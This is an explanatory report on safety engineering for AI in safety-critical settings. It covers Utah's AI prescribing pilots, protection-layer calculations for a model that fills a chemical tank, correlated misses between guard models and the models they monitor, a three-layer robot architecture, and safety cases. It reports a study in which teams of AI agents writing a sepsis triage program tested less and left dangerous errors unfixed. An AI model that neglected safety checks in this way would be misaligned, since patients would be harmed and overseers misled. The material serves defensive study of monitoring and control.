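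A contract can keep some liability with the supplier. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a trial in Utah in which an AI prescribes acne treatments. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company fully responsible for monitoring the service and forbids it from using its terms of use to exclude liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. This protects patients, but it does not settle how a court would divide the blame between the company and a physician who had approved the prescription.

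### Utah's pilot, where supervision loosens in stages

Nolla's AI prescribes only skin-applied treatments for adults, and it does not treat severe acne. The patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face with a phone. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the AI can choose only from treatment pathways approved in advance.

Physicians supervise less closely as the pilot goes on. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two physicians independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before the patient receives it. In the second stage, for up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a physician.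 ASCO AI in Oncology instead mentions one approving physician, daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third.

To move on, the company must reach 95% agreement with physicians, have no serious adverse events and obtain the state's written approval. The 95% bound of roughly 3/*n* gives an idea of what each stage could detect:

| Stage | Cases reviewed | Highest plausible rate of dangerous prescriptions if reviewers find none |
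|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | 100 | 3% |
| Review afterwards | 500 | 0.6% |
| Monthly sample, assuming 1,000 prescriptions a month | 100 | 3% for that month |

If the 500 patients include the first 100, the second stage adds only 400 cases and its bound rises to 0.75%. All these figures assume that each patient has one prescription and that reviewers recognise every dangerous one. If reviewers recognise only half, the bounds double.

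The first stage can reveal common faults, but an error that affects one prescription in 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 100 cases. The absence of serious adverse events at this stage is weak evidence that the AI is safe, because physicians have already removed the prescriptions they thought unsafe.

Reviewers' agreement with an AI is a weak measure of its performance. If reviewers disagree with the AI in five of 100 cases, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 10%. Nolla says that clinicians agree with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations, but that could be because the AI is excellent or because reviewers accept whatever they see. The company could tell these apart by having physicians choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice.

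In Utah's earlier trial, an AI from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs. Physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic's own physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew during the first five months. Slides from the State of Utah add that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. If doctors agree with each other in about 91% of cases, even an AI as good as a doctor would struggle to reach 95% agreement with doctors who decide independently. Acne may be simpler because the AI has few treatments to choose from, but a very high score could also mean that the reviewers are deferring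 to the AI.

The severity of disagreements is more informative than their number. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that, about three months into the renewal trial, the company had rated the disputed cases no higher than "minor-to-moderate risk". The state later began an independent evaluation, which is valuable because the company had been assessing its own AI.

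The second stage of the acne pilot provides the first evidence of what happens when no physician checks prescriptions before patients receive them. Physician review can no longer prevent immediate harm, because a patient may use the wrong cream for several days before a physician reads the case. The stage can be as short as eight weeks, so slower harm may not appear before the company applies to move on. An error that affects one prescription in 1,000 has about a 40% chance of occurring at least once among 500 patients.

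**The third stage** is suited to tracking common errors over time but is slow to catch rare ones. The AI would have to issue 29 dangerous prescriptions before the 10% sample had a 95% chance of including at least one, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. Physicians must also review every reported side effect, which helps with harm that patients notice, such as a burning rash, but not if the AI mistakes another skin disease for acne and the patient waits for the cream to work. The reviewers would find more errors if they added unusual cases, such as blurred photographs or contradictory answers, to the random sample.

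To show that fewer than one patient in 10,000 suffers serious harm, the company would need to observe about 30,000 patients without a case. None of the stages includes nearly that many patients. The pilot is defensible mainly because the AI can't prescribe tablets or invent a treatment, which limits the damage from an error that no physician sees. If Utah applied the same three stages to blood thinners, the statistics would be the same, but a missed error could kill a patient.

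### Should a person rank above a better model?

The York engineers ranked human control above intrinsic controls such as retraining, but called the order debatable. The evidence supports their doubt. No single rank suits both a radiologist who reads the mammogram and a doctor who reads a model's diagnosis and clicks "accept", because they are different kinds of control.

The two controls also affect each other. In the earlier example, retraining cut the wrong doses in 1,000 notes from 40 to 20, and a pharmacist who caught 80% of them left four. That assumed the pharmacist would stay as alert when errors became half as common. If the catch rate fell to 60%, eight wrong doses would remain, the same number as without the retraining.

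A team should therefore rank human supervision above retraining only if all five conditions hold and a test with planted errors shows that the supervisor catches the errors. Otherwise, the team should improve the model first. Retraining does not make a poor human check safe to rely on, and the team may still have to narrow the model's task, as Utah did.

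## Allocating layers of protection

Once a team has chosen its controls, it has to work out whether together they are enough. Chemical engineers do this with layer of protection analysis (LOPA). According to *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (Wen, 2023), the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, proposed the method in 1993.

The analysis takes one accident at a time. An initiating event starts the accident, and each layer of protection has a chance to stop it. Harm follows only if every layer fails. If PFD stands for a layer's probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when it is needed, then:

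frequency of harm = frequency of the initiating event × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ

### A model that fills a tank

Suppose a language model controls deliveries to a storage tank at a chemical depot. It sends 1,000 commands a year, and one in 1,000 would overfill the tank if nothing stopped it. For a human task, HSE's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) multiplies how many times a year someone does the task by the chance of an error each time. The same calculation for the model gives one dangerous command a year.

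Liquid that escapes from the site could kill one person. HSE treats an accident with one death as broadly acceptable if it is expected less than once in 100,000 years, so the team sets a target of 0.00001 a year. It has three layers:

| Layer | PFD | Yearly frequency if this layer and those above it fail |
|---|---|---|
| An interlock shuts the inlet valve when the level is too high | 0.01 | 0.01 |
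| An operator responds to a high-level alarm | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| A containment wall around the tank holds the spill | 0.01 | 0.00001 |

The three layers just meet the target. The first two figures are ordinary, since Wen lists 0.01 as typical for an automatic control loop and 0.1 for an operator's response to an alarm.

The figure for the wall is harder to defend. SEPA's *All Measures Necessary* (2016), British regulators' guidance on preventing pollution, says that the PFD of such a wall rises with the severity of the accident and with any departure from good practice. For the drains and lagoons beyond the wall, it says a PFD below 0.1 is unlikely. If the depot's wall failed once in ten spills, the frequency of harm would be ten times the target.

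The wall also contains only liquid. HSE published its guidance after the explosion at Buncefield, an English fuel depot where about 300 tonnes of petrol overflowed from one tank. The vapour spread as far as 250 metres before it ignited, so a wall around the tank would not count as a layer of protection against such an explosion.

The calculation goes out of date if the depot changes how it uses the model. HSE warns that the number of times a tank is filled may rise for commercial reasons without anyone revisiting the analysis. If the depot doubled the number of commands, the frequency of harm would double. A new version of the model could also change the share of dangerous commands, so the team would have to test it again.

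A better model could reduce how much protection the layers must provide, but only up to a point. Even if the depot's records showed a lower failure rate, HSE's limit for ordinary control systems means the analysis could not assume a rate below one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, which is about one in 11 years, or 0.09 a year. At that rate, the layers would still have to reduce the frequency of harm almost 9,000-fold.

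### What counts as a layer

Analysts normally count a control as a layer only if it passes four tests:

- Specific: it can prevent this particular accident, or its harm, by itself.
- Independent: it works regardless of what started the accident and of whether the other layers have failed.
- Dependable: evidence supports the PFD that the team claims for it.
- Auditable: other people can test it and inspect the records of its tests and repairs.

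A prompt that tells the model never to overfill the tank fails the second test, because it relies on the model that is making the mistake. An operator who sees only the model's summary of the tank's state fails it for the same reason. A rented guard model may fail the fourth test if its supplier can change it without telling the depot.

Even experienced industries make mistakes when allocating layers of protection. UKOPA (2025), the association of British pipeline operators, reports that regulators reviewed a sample of assessments completed after Buncefield and found fundamental errors in how companies had calculated and assigned independent layers. HSE cites another review in which the lists of initiating events were incomplete, so companies may have underestimated how often their layers would have to act.

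A tank can overflow for several reasons, and the layers that stop one cause may not stop another. Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, explains that analysts can start from one initiating event and work out the PFD that a new safety system would need, or apply the method to each event. If the tank's inlet valve sticks open once in 20 years, the interlock cannot help, because it works by closing that valve. The operator can still stop the pump and the wall can hold the spill, so the frequency of harm from this cause alone is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.00005 a year, which is five times the tank's target.

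An interlock that also stopped the pump would reduce the stuck valve's contribution a hundredfold. But the team has to add up the frequencies from all causes, and the model's errors alone account for the whole target frequency. The team needs a stronger layer against those errors to leave room for other causes.

### When demands are frequent

The formula assumes that a layer rarely has to act. An interlock can break without anyone noticing and stay broken until the next test. If it breaks once in 50 years on average and technicians test it once a year, each fault lasts about six months before they find it. The interlock is therefore out of order 1% of the time, which gives a PFD of 0.01.

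If the model sent 100 dangerous commands a year, about one every 50 years would get past the interlock, because the interlock breaks only that often, provided that staff repair it as soon as a dangerous command gets through. The formula would wrongly predict one a year. Testing the interlock more often would barely help, because a dangerous command would usually reveal the fault within days. This is why the safety integrity levels use failures per hour, not a PFD, for layers that act more than once a year. The tank, with one dangerous command a year, is at the limit for using a PFD.

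Guard models need different treatment because they mostly fail by missing particular errors, rather than by breaking and staying broken. If a guard misses 10% of dangerous commands, testing it more often won't lower that rate. Its misses therefore grow in proportion to use, while the interlock's level off. A guard can also break and stay broken like the interlock, for example if an update makes it approve everything until someone notices.

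### Replacing the operator with a guard model

The depot's managers might replace the operator with a guard model to save money. In tests, the guard misses 10% of dangerous commands, the same as the operator, so the calculation appears to give the same result.

However, the guard and the filling model are sister models, built by one company from much the same data. The guard misses 50% of the filling model's errors, so the real frequency of harm is 1 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.00005 a year, which is five times the target.

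Both percentages can be correct. Suppose the testers used 1,000 dangerous commands, of which only 50 came from the filling model. If the guard missed 25 of those 50 (50%) and 75 of the other 950, it missed 100 in total (10%). The depot needs the 50% figure, because the only dangerous commands the guard will receive in use are the filling model's errors.

The formula is exact only if each PFD is the chance that a layer fails *given that the layers before it have failed*. Multiplying separately measured PFDs works when the layers are independent.

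### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure occurs when two or more components fail for the same reason. SEPA gives the example of a tank with a high-level alarm and an automatic shut-off. If both use the same level sensor and it fails, neither will work, so the company may count only one layer instead of the two it could count with separate sensors. If the alarm and interlock in the depot's original design shared a sensor, the operator could not be counted as a separate layer, and the calculated result would be ten times the target.

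Duplicate devices have a similar problem. Suppose two identical interlocks each fail on 1% of demands, and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause, such as a technician entering the same wrong limit in both. They fail together on about 0.11% of demands, eleven times the 0.01% obtained by multiplying their failure rates.

For two checks that miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the errors, the share that both miss cannot exceed the smaller of the two. Two checks that each miss 5% may together miss 0.25% if they are independent, and up to 5% if they miss the same errors. They could even miss nothing, if each caught everything that the other missed. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact share for any correlation ρ between the errors:

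share missed by both = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is what independent checks would miss, and the second is the effect of correlation. The table applies the formula to pairs of equally good checks with a correlation of 0.25, which is about what Gorbett and colleagues measured between the text answers of different models.

| Each check misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, if ρ = 0.25 | Both miss, at worst |
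|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 8% | 20% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 1.4% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.025% | 0.1% |

Correlation matters more as the checks get better. It doubles the misses in the first row and multiplies them by 250 in the last. When two equally good checks have a correlation of 0.25, the second can reduce misses at most fourfold, however accurate both become. A tenfold reduction from the second check would require a correlation below 0.1.

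### How often language models share errors

Models from different companies tend to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. On another set of 12,032 questions, pairs from a group of 349 models agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

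Some of this agreement comes from the questions themselves, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. Kim and colleagues also measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, which doesn't show how often both are wrong. The result matters most for a guard that works out its own answer and compares it with the other model's. Such a guard raises an alarm whenever the answers differ, even if both are wrong, but it misses the error when both models make the same mistake.

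In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared each pair of models with the rest to account for tempting wrong answers. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and used a compression program to measure how differently each pair wrote. Such a program can shrink two texts more by compressing them together if they share patterns. Pairs that wrote more differently tended to share fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated sets of test questions, but the link was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning.

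The researchers then let groups of five models vote. The 200 groups with the most varied writing gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. Choosing models this way takes little work because nobody has to label any errors. But it removes only one wrong answer in ten, whereas moving up one safety integrity level requires removing nine in ten. Requiring four of the five models to agree made the varied groups decline to answer more often, but did not make the answers they gave more reliable.

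A common suggestion is to buy the guard from a different company than the main model. Gorbett and colleagues tested a version of this idea with 15 open models from five families. They had pairs of models judge whether the same statements were true and counted how often both accepted a false one. They read the models' judgements both from their text answers and with probes, which are simple classifiers that detect signs of truth in a model's internal activity.

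Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 with one kind of probe, but hardly changed the share of false statements that both models accepted, which was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another kind of probe, the share was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so which two models are paired matters far more than whether they come from different families.

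In the same study, a second probe would add only weak protection against the first one's errors. When the more accurate of the two probes was wrong, the other disagreed with it only about 40% of the time, so as a layer of protection it would have a PFD of about 0.6.

Gorbett and colleagues conclude that a guard's accuracy matters more than its family, but this may not hold for the most accurate guards. The probes in their study were wrong on roughly a fifth of the false statements. That error rate is close to the one in the first row of the table above, where correlation accounts for only half of the shared misses. If accuracy improved while the correlation stayed the same, correlation would soon account for nearly all of the shared misses. The study also used general test statements, so the percentages may differ for tank commands or prescriptions.

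Teams should therefore test the specific model and guard they intend to use together. The depot could collect dangerous commands that the filling model produces in simulation and count how many the guard misses. Claiming a PFD of 0.1 requires about 30 dangerous commands. At one a year, collecting them in live operation would take about 30 years.

Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about a statement and its opposite, such as whether one number is below another and whether it is above it. A model that accepts both must be wrong about at least one. The depot could ask both models whether a delivery will fit in the tank and, separately, whether it will overflow the tank. But this check misses the error if each model's wrong answers are consistent with each other.

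### Agents that leave the checking to others

Layers can also weaken each other. If each checker expects another one to find the errors, all of them may check less.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues found this in groups of AI agents in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026). They asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents running on the same model. The program had to detect at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both on the test data, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

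Programs written by teams of agents detected a smaller share of sepsis cases than programs written by one agent. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview (the most capable of the five models), 36 for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The Mythos Preview teams tested the finished program less often, found its dangerous errors less often, and were less likely to try to fix those they found. Across the models, differences in these three steps statistically accounted for 84% of the gap.

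Adding reviewers did not reliably help. The researchers tried review by separate agents, by fellow programmers and by the manager, each with and without instructions to focus on safety. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, let it change any part of the program, and have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work.

The evidence has limits. Another AI model, which had access to each run's outcome, labelled the agents' behaviour, although it had to support its labels with quotations. All the agents were Claude models. On a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so a team can't predict the effect from a model's general ability. The agents were writing software, and nobody knows whether guards that check live commands would become less strict in the same way.

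Adding a second checker can make a system miss more errors, and the possible increase is large enough to test for. If one checker working alone misses 20% of errors, but two working together each miss 50% because they rely on each other, the pair misses 25% even if their misses are independent. The depot should therefore measure each layer's probability of failure on demand (PFD) with the other layers in place.

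### A table of failure modes and layers

The multiplication is easy compared with finding out which layers work against which failures. A table makes this visible:

1. List the dangerous failure modes from the hazard analysis, one per row. Include faults in equipment and data as well as the model's errors.
2. Give each layer a column. In each cell, write whether the layer can stop that failure in time, and why.
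3. For each layer, record its sensors, data, power supply, software and supplier. Ask suppliers which model their product runs on, because two brands may use the same one.
4. Look for rows with no effective layer, and for rows in which several layers depend on the same thing.
5. Calculate the frequency of harm for each row, counting layers that share a dependency as one unless there is evidence that they fail separately. Add up the rows and compare the total with the target.

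Asking suppliers may not reveal every connection between models. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A team should therefore compare the errors of any two models it wants to count as separate layers.

For the depot, suppose that the operator stays and the guard model is an addition. Everything that measures the level uses one sensor. Part of the table might look like this:

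| Failure mode | Interlock | Guard model | Operator | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model orders more liquid than the tank can hold | Shuts the valve | Misses half of these errors | Responds to the alarm | Holds the spill |
| The level sensor sticks at a low reading | Fails: same sensor | Fails: same reading | Fails: no alarm, and the same reading on screen | Holds the spill |
| The inlet valve sticks open | Fails: needs that valve | No effect: the command was correct | Stops the pump | Holds the spill |
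| The model sends acid to a tank whose contents react with it to release toxic gas | No effect: the level is normal | Not tested on this | No alarm | No effect on gas |

The second row lists four layers, but only one works when the sensor sticks. If that happens once in 50 years, and the model relies on the sensor to determine when to stop filling, the frequency of harm is 0.02 × 0.01, or 0.0002 a year, which is 20 times the target. Giving the interlock its own sensor would reduce the frequency to 0.000002 a year.

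In the first row, the interlock and the operator's alarm also both depend on the sensor, so the team cannot multiply the two PFDs as it did before. A separate sensor for the interlock would solve this problem too.

The last row has no layer that the team can count on. The depot needs a new control, because a better level sensor or a higher wall would address only overfilling. One option is software that opens the valve only if the combination of the delivery and the tank's contents is on a fixed list of safe combinations. That software should read the tank's contents from a record that the model cannot change. If the model and the software both rely on the same wrong record, they will approve the same dangerous delivery.

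A team should enter "stops it" in a cell only if it has evidence that the control stops that row's failure mode, because a guard with a good average score may have no effect on a particular failure mode. Filling in the table often shows that the team has several controls for the most familiar failure and none for a less familiar one.

### Do intent, surroundings and motion need separate layers?

The last row of the depot's table describes a different kind of danger from the others, because the tank fills normally but the delivery itself is wrong. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that any system in which a language model acts on the world needs at least three layers for three kinds of danger.

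In one example, a carer tells a care-home robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone during rest periods. The first layer checks intent, and would reject a plan that doesn't match the request or the rules, such as a route through a bathroom with the cameras on. The second checks the surroundings, and would block actions in conditions the robot isn't approved for, such as visiting Room 15 during a clinical procedure. The third controls motion, and would stop the robot when a resident steps into its path and limit the force of its arm when it hands over a glass.

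The argument runs as follows:

1. The robot must not start an unauthorised plan, because it may be unable to undo a physical action. A check on intent therefore has to finish before the robot acts.
2. Whether the surroundings are safe depends on their actual state, which nobody can know until the sensors have measured it.
3. Whether the motion is safe depends on the path the robot actually takes, which does not exist until it moves.
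4. The three checks therefore need information that becomes available at three different times.
5. A design that merges two of them must either make a check without the information it needs, or perform the checks one after the other inside a single component. In the second case, it still has three layers, but they are hidden.

The second premise has good support. The factory example with the light curtain showed that a check based only on the words of a command cannot distinguish a safe case from a dangerous one. A simulation could predict the surroundings and the motion, but its predictions may be wrong.

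The conclusion is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The argument shows that three checks have to happen at different times, but not that they need three separate devices, because the fifth step counts a single component that makes three checks as three layers. Bensalem and colleagues reply that layers hidden within one component are harder to inspect and measure. That is a good reason to separate them, but it does not prove that a design without separate layers is unsafe.

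The boundaries between the checks are also less clear than the argument requires. The robot may have to look into the room to find out whether the resident is asleep, even though "Do not disturb during rest periods" sounds like a matter of intent. Surroundings also change while the robot moves, so the second check has to continue alongside the third. Bensalem and colleagues accept this, but want the assessment of the surroundings fixed before the robot moves, so that the motion controller can rely on it. That is a sensible design, but others are possible.

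Some applications can avoid one of the checks by limiting the worst case. Bensalem and colleagues consider such limits too restrictive for practical use. They often are for a robot that has to lift people, but less so for one too light and slow to hurt anyone it bumps into. For the lighter robot, a designer could use a small motor in place of much of the check on motion.

In the care home, harm can follow if any one of the three layers fails, because even a perfect motion controller will carry out a forbidden plan. The layers are therefore not backups for each other as they are in LOPA, where harm requires every layer to fail. Bensalem and colleagues illustrate this with success rates of 95% for intent, 90% for surroundings and 92% for motion. If failures are independent, all three checks succeed in 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92, or 79%, of cases, so the robot is unsafe in the other 21%. A team that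 mistook the layers for backups would multiply the failure rates instead and get 0.04%.

Correlated failures make backups less useful, but they help when every check has to succeed, because the failures fall on fewer cases. If the three checks failed together as often as possible, the robot would be safe in 90% of cases instead of 79%.

One of the paper's formulas is unsafe to use because it gives an upper limit on safety, which the paper presents as an improved lower limit. The formula takes a simple lower limit and adds the chances that each pair of checks fails together. In the paper's example it gives 83.0%, above the exact figure of 82.6% under the same assumptions, so a team that relied on it could overstate how safe its system is. The simple lower limit, 77% in this example, is valid.

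A team can combine the two ideas by giving each of the three checks its own backup. If each backup worked independently and caught 90% of its check's failures, the failure rates would drop to 0.5%, 1% and 0.8%, and the robot would be unsafe in about 2.3% of cases. Improving only the motion controller would achieve much less, because even if it were perfect, failures of the other two checks would leave the robot unsafe in 14.5% of cases.

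## The safety case, the rules in force and changes to the model

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers need one because hazard logs, test results and failure calculations do not show that a system is safe enough to use until someone explains how they fit together. Habli and colleagues trace the practice to Britain's nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the 1957 Windscale fire. The offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha explosion in 1988, and the construction industry adopted safety cases for high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. The regulator sets goals and the company has to show how it meets them, which suits a technology that changes faster than anyone can write detailed rules.

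### Claim, argument and evidence

For the chemical depot in the previous section, one part of the case might look like this:

- **Claim:** Errors by the language model that fills the tank cause a fatal spill no more than once in 100,000 years.
- **Argument:** The model sends one dangerous command a year. Harm follows only if the interlock, the operator and the wall all fail, and the chance of that is 1 in 100,000.
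- **Evidence:** Results of simulated deliveries, yearly interlock tests, alarm drills and inspections of the wall.
- **Assumptions:** The depot sends at most 1,000 commands a year and uses the version of the model that it tested. An operator is always on duty, and the layers fail independently.

The evidence usually supports a narrower claim than the team needs. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish what a team measured from the useful claim it draws from the measurement. For example, a team might measure that the model sent no dangerous command in 3,000 simulated deliveries and claim that it will send at most one in 1,000 real deliveries. That claim also needs a reason to believe that the simulations resemble real deliveries.

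Bloomfield and Rushby want the case to include defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim may be wrong. The team must refute each one or accept it as a residual risk. For the depot, one defeater is that the interlock and the alarm read the same sensor, which a wiring diagram could refute. Another is that the operator may be outside unloading a lorry when the alarm sounds. Drills with the operator in the control room would not refute that. Refuted defeaters stay in the case so that later reviewers who have the same doubt can see how the team dealt with it.

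The assumptions and requirements need the most scrutiny. Bloomfield and Rushby report that the failures behind modern aircraft accidents lay in the safety requirements, and that no accident came from a failure to verify that the aircraft's systems met them. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, nobody had properly addressed the danger of a single faulty sensor.

Official procedures are a common source of wrong assumptions. Habli and colleagues describe a study of infusions in intensive care, where nurses should have a written prescription before they give a drug. In an emergency, a doctor may tell the nurse to give the drug before the prescription is written. An AI that required an electronic prescription first would follow the procedure but delay urgent treatment.

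### How the BIG argument connects the parts

A case for an application built on a general-purpose model has to combine claims about very different things. York's BIG argument (short for "balanced, integrated and grounded") arranges them in four linked arguments. For the depot, they might cover the following:

| Argument | What the depot has to show | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | The neighbours do not bear the risk of a spill without any benefit | The depot, after consulting the neighbours |
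| Wider system | The interlock, operator and wall make harm rare enough, including in abnormal conditions | The depot |
| Purpose-specific model | A small model trained to spot incompatible chemicals misses few enough of them | Whoever trained that model |
| General-purpose model | The filling model's dangerous abilities and tendencies are absent or under control | Mainly the supplier |

The links between the arguments matter as much as the arguments themselves. Habli and colleagues illustrate these links with a satellite that uses a neural network to detect wildfires. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire, so the system must detect 95% of the active fires in its images, locate them within 200 metres and raise the alert within three hours. Another hazard is that a false alert draws crews away from a real fire, so the system must raise no more false alerts than an existing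 service, which averages 52 a month. Each figure for the network therefore traces back to a real-world hazard. For the purpose-specific model, AMLAS extends these links to the training data.

The chain is weakest at the general-purpose model. Even with a sound argument from the supplier about dangerous abilities, the depot would not know whether the model confuses litres with cubic metres, so it has to test that itself. If the depot adds retrieval to improve the answers, Habli and colleagues suggest justifying the addition in the purpose-specific argument.

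Responsibility divides along similar lines. Bloomfield and Rushby list eight steps of safety engineering and assign the first five to the application's developers: describing the surroundings, setting the system's requirements, finding the hazards, writing the safety requirements and checking that these deal with the hazards. Some evidence can come only from the supplier:

- what data it used for training, and what it changed between versions
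- which failures its own tests and other customers have revealed
- when it will replace or retire a version
- which other products run on the same model.

Buyers can ask for much of this in the contract. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, covers the computer systems that control physical equipment. It advises operators to obtain details of any AI in a product, including where the model runs, and to obtain control over when to disable it. The vendor should also tell them if it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or act inappropriately. If a vendor refuses these terms, the depot's safety case should not rely on anything about the model that the depot cannot test.

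### Can a case convince when nobody understands the model?

Sceptics object that nobody understands large language models well enough to justify them the way engineers justify conventional software. Bloomfield and Rushby say the remaining methods, such as random tests and red teaming, give "very low confidence".

Even a small doubt about a safety argument can greatly raise the expected failure rate. Suppose a team argues that a system fails dangerously once in a million uses, and is 95% sure that the argument is right. If the argument is wrong, the system might fail dangerously once in 100 uses. The expected failure rate is then 0.95 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.05 × 1/100, or about one in 2,000, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong. To bring the expected rate down to two in a million, the team would have to be 99.99% sure.

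The main reply is that a safety case concerns the whole system. If a team is wrong about a model that actually fails once in 100 uses, an independent guard that misses only one dangerous command in 1,000 cuts the rate to one failure in 100,000 uses. If the team is 95% confident in the model, the expected rate is about one in two million, provided that the argument for the guard is sound. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this reasoning, so the two sides disagree little about machines whose commands a simple device can check.

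They disagree more about systems without such a guard, such as a scribe or a chatbot. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) think a combination of extensions to conventional methods may narrow, though not necessarily close, the gap for autonomous systems. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), likewise says that AI cannot show compliance with conventional good practice in the usual way and needs "alternative safety arguments".

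Some critics object to safety cases as such. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt argues that they harm developers' thinking, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The danger is familiar in engineering, where the review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 criticised safety cases that had become paperwork. Habli and colleagues concede that there is no robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation, and that industries adopt them largely because they seem sensible.

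Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence from the start of development until the system is retired. In their view, many cases for advanced AI models go wrong by arguing only that pre-release tests found nothing bad. This reply answers Greenblatt better than it answers Bloomfield and Rushby. A hospital that rents a model cannot see the supplier's design decisions, and even the supplier may not know which of them would prevent a missed allergy.

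A safety case can be useful even when it fails to convince. Feakins and colleagues drew one up for the voice-controlled car, limited to the hazard of delayed steering, but could not complete the branches on fine-tuning, a safety monitor or the model's response time. A manufacturer that took this result seriously would not give the model control of the steering. For a model without a guard, a case can convince only if it makes a modest claim that tests can support, such as a failure rate of one in 1,000, and only if an error that gets through would do little harm.

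### What the rules require in December 2026

Few of the rules deal directly with general-purpose models in safety-critical work:

| Document | Subject | Treatment of general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in and around safety functions, in any industry | No section heading names them |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, its successor | The same | The scope proposed for its guidance refers to AI technology in general |
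| ISO 21448 | Hazards in cars that arise without a fault | General rules, which also apply to a slow model |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | A few short sections on value alignment |
| CISA guidance | AI in industrial control systems | Names language models and advises against safety decisions by them |
| EU AI Act | AI systems in general, with extra duties for high-risk ones | Names them, but most high-risk duties do not apply yet |

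**Functional safety.** ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is a technical report, so it offers information but sets no requirements. It covers three uses: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps to design a safety function. The depot's interlock belongs to the second group. The report has sections on drift, monitoring and feedback from incidents. It also lists the lack of a specification written in advance as a problem for testing AI. This problem is especially serious for a model with no particular purpose.

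The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is to have requirements in Part 1, guidance in Part 2 and examples in Part 3. The comment period on a committee draft of Part 3 ended in April 2026. A company should not claim compliance with a draft, because the text can still change.

**Cars.** ISO 21448, which covers the safety of the intended function, sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. The aim is to shrink both hazardous groups, known and unknown. A language model enlarges the unknown group because nobody can list everything a driver might say. ISO/PAS 8800 adds value alignment, which means that the system acts in line with human values and does what people intend. The standard's suggested methods include adversarial testing, writing instructions and changing the model's reward.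 A car maker can do the first two itself but usually cannot change the reward.

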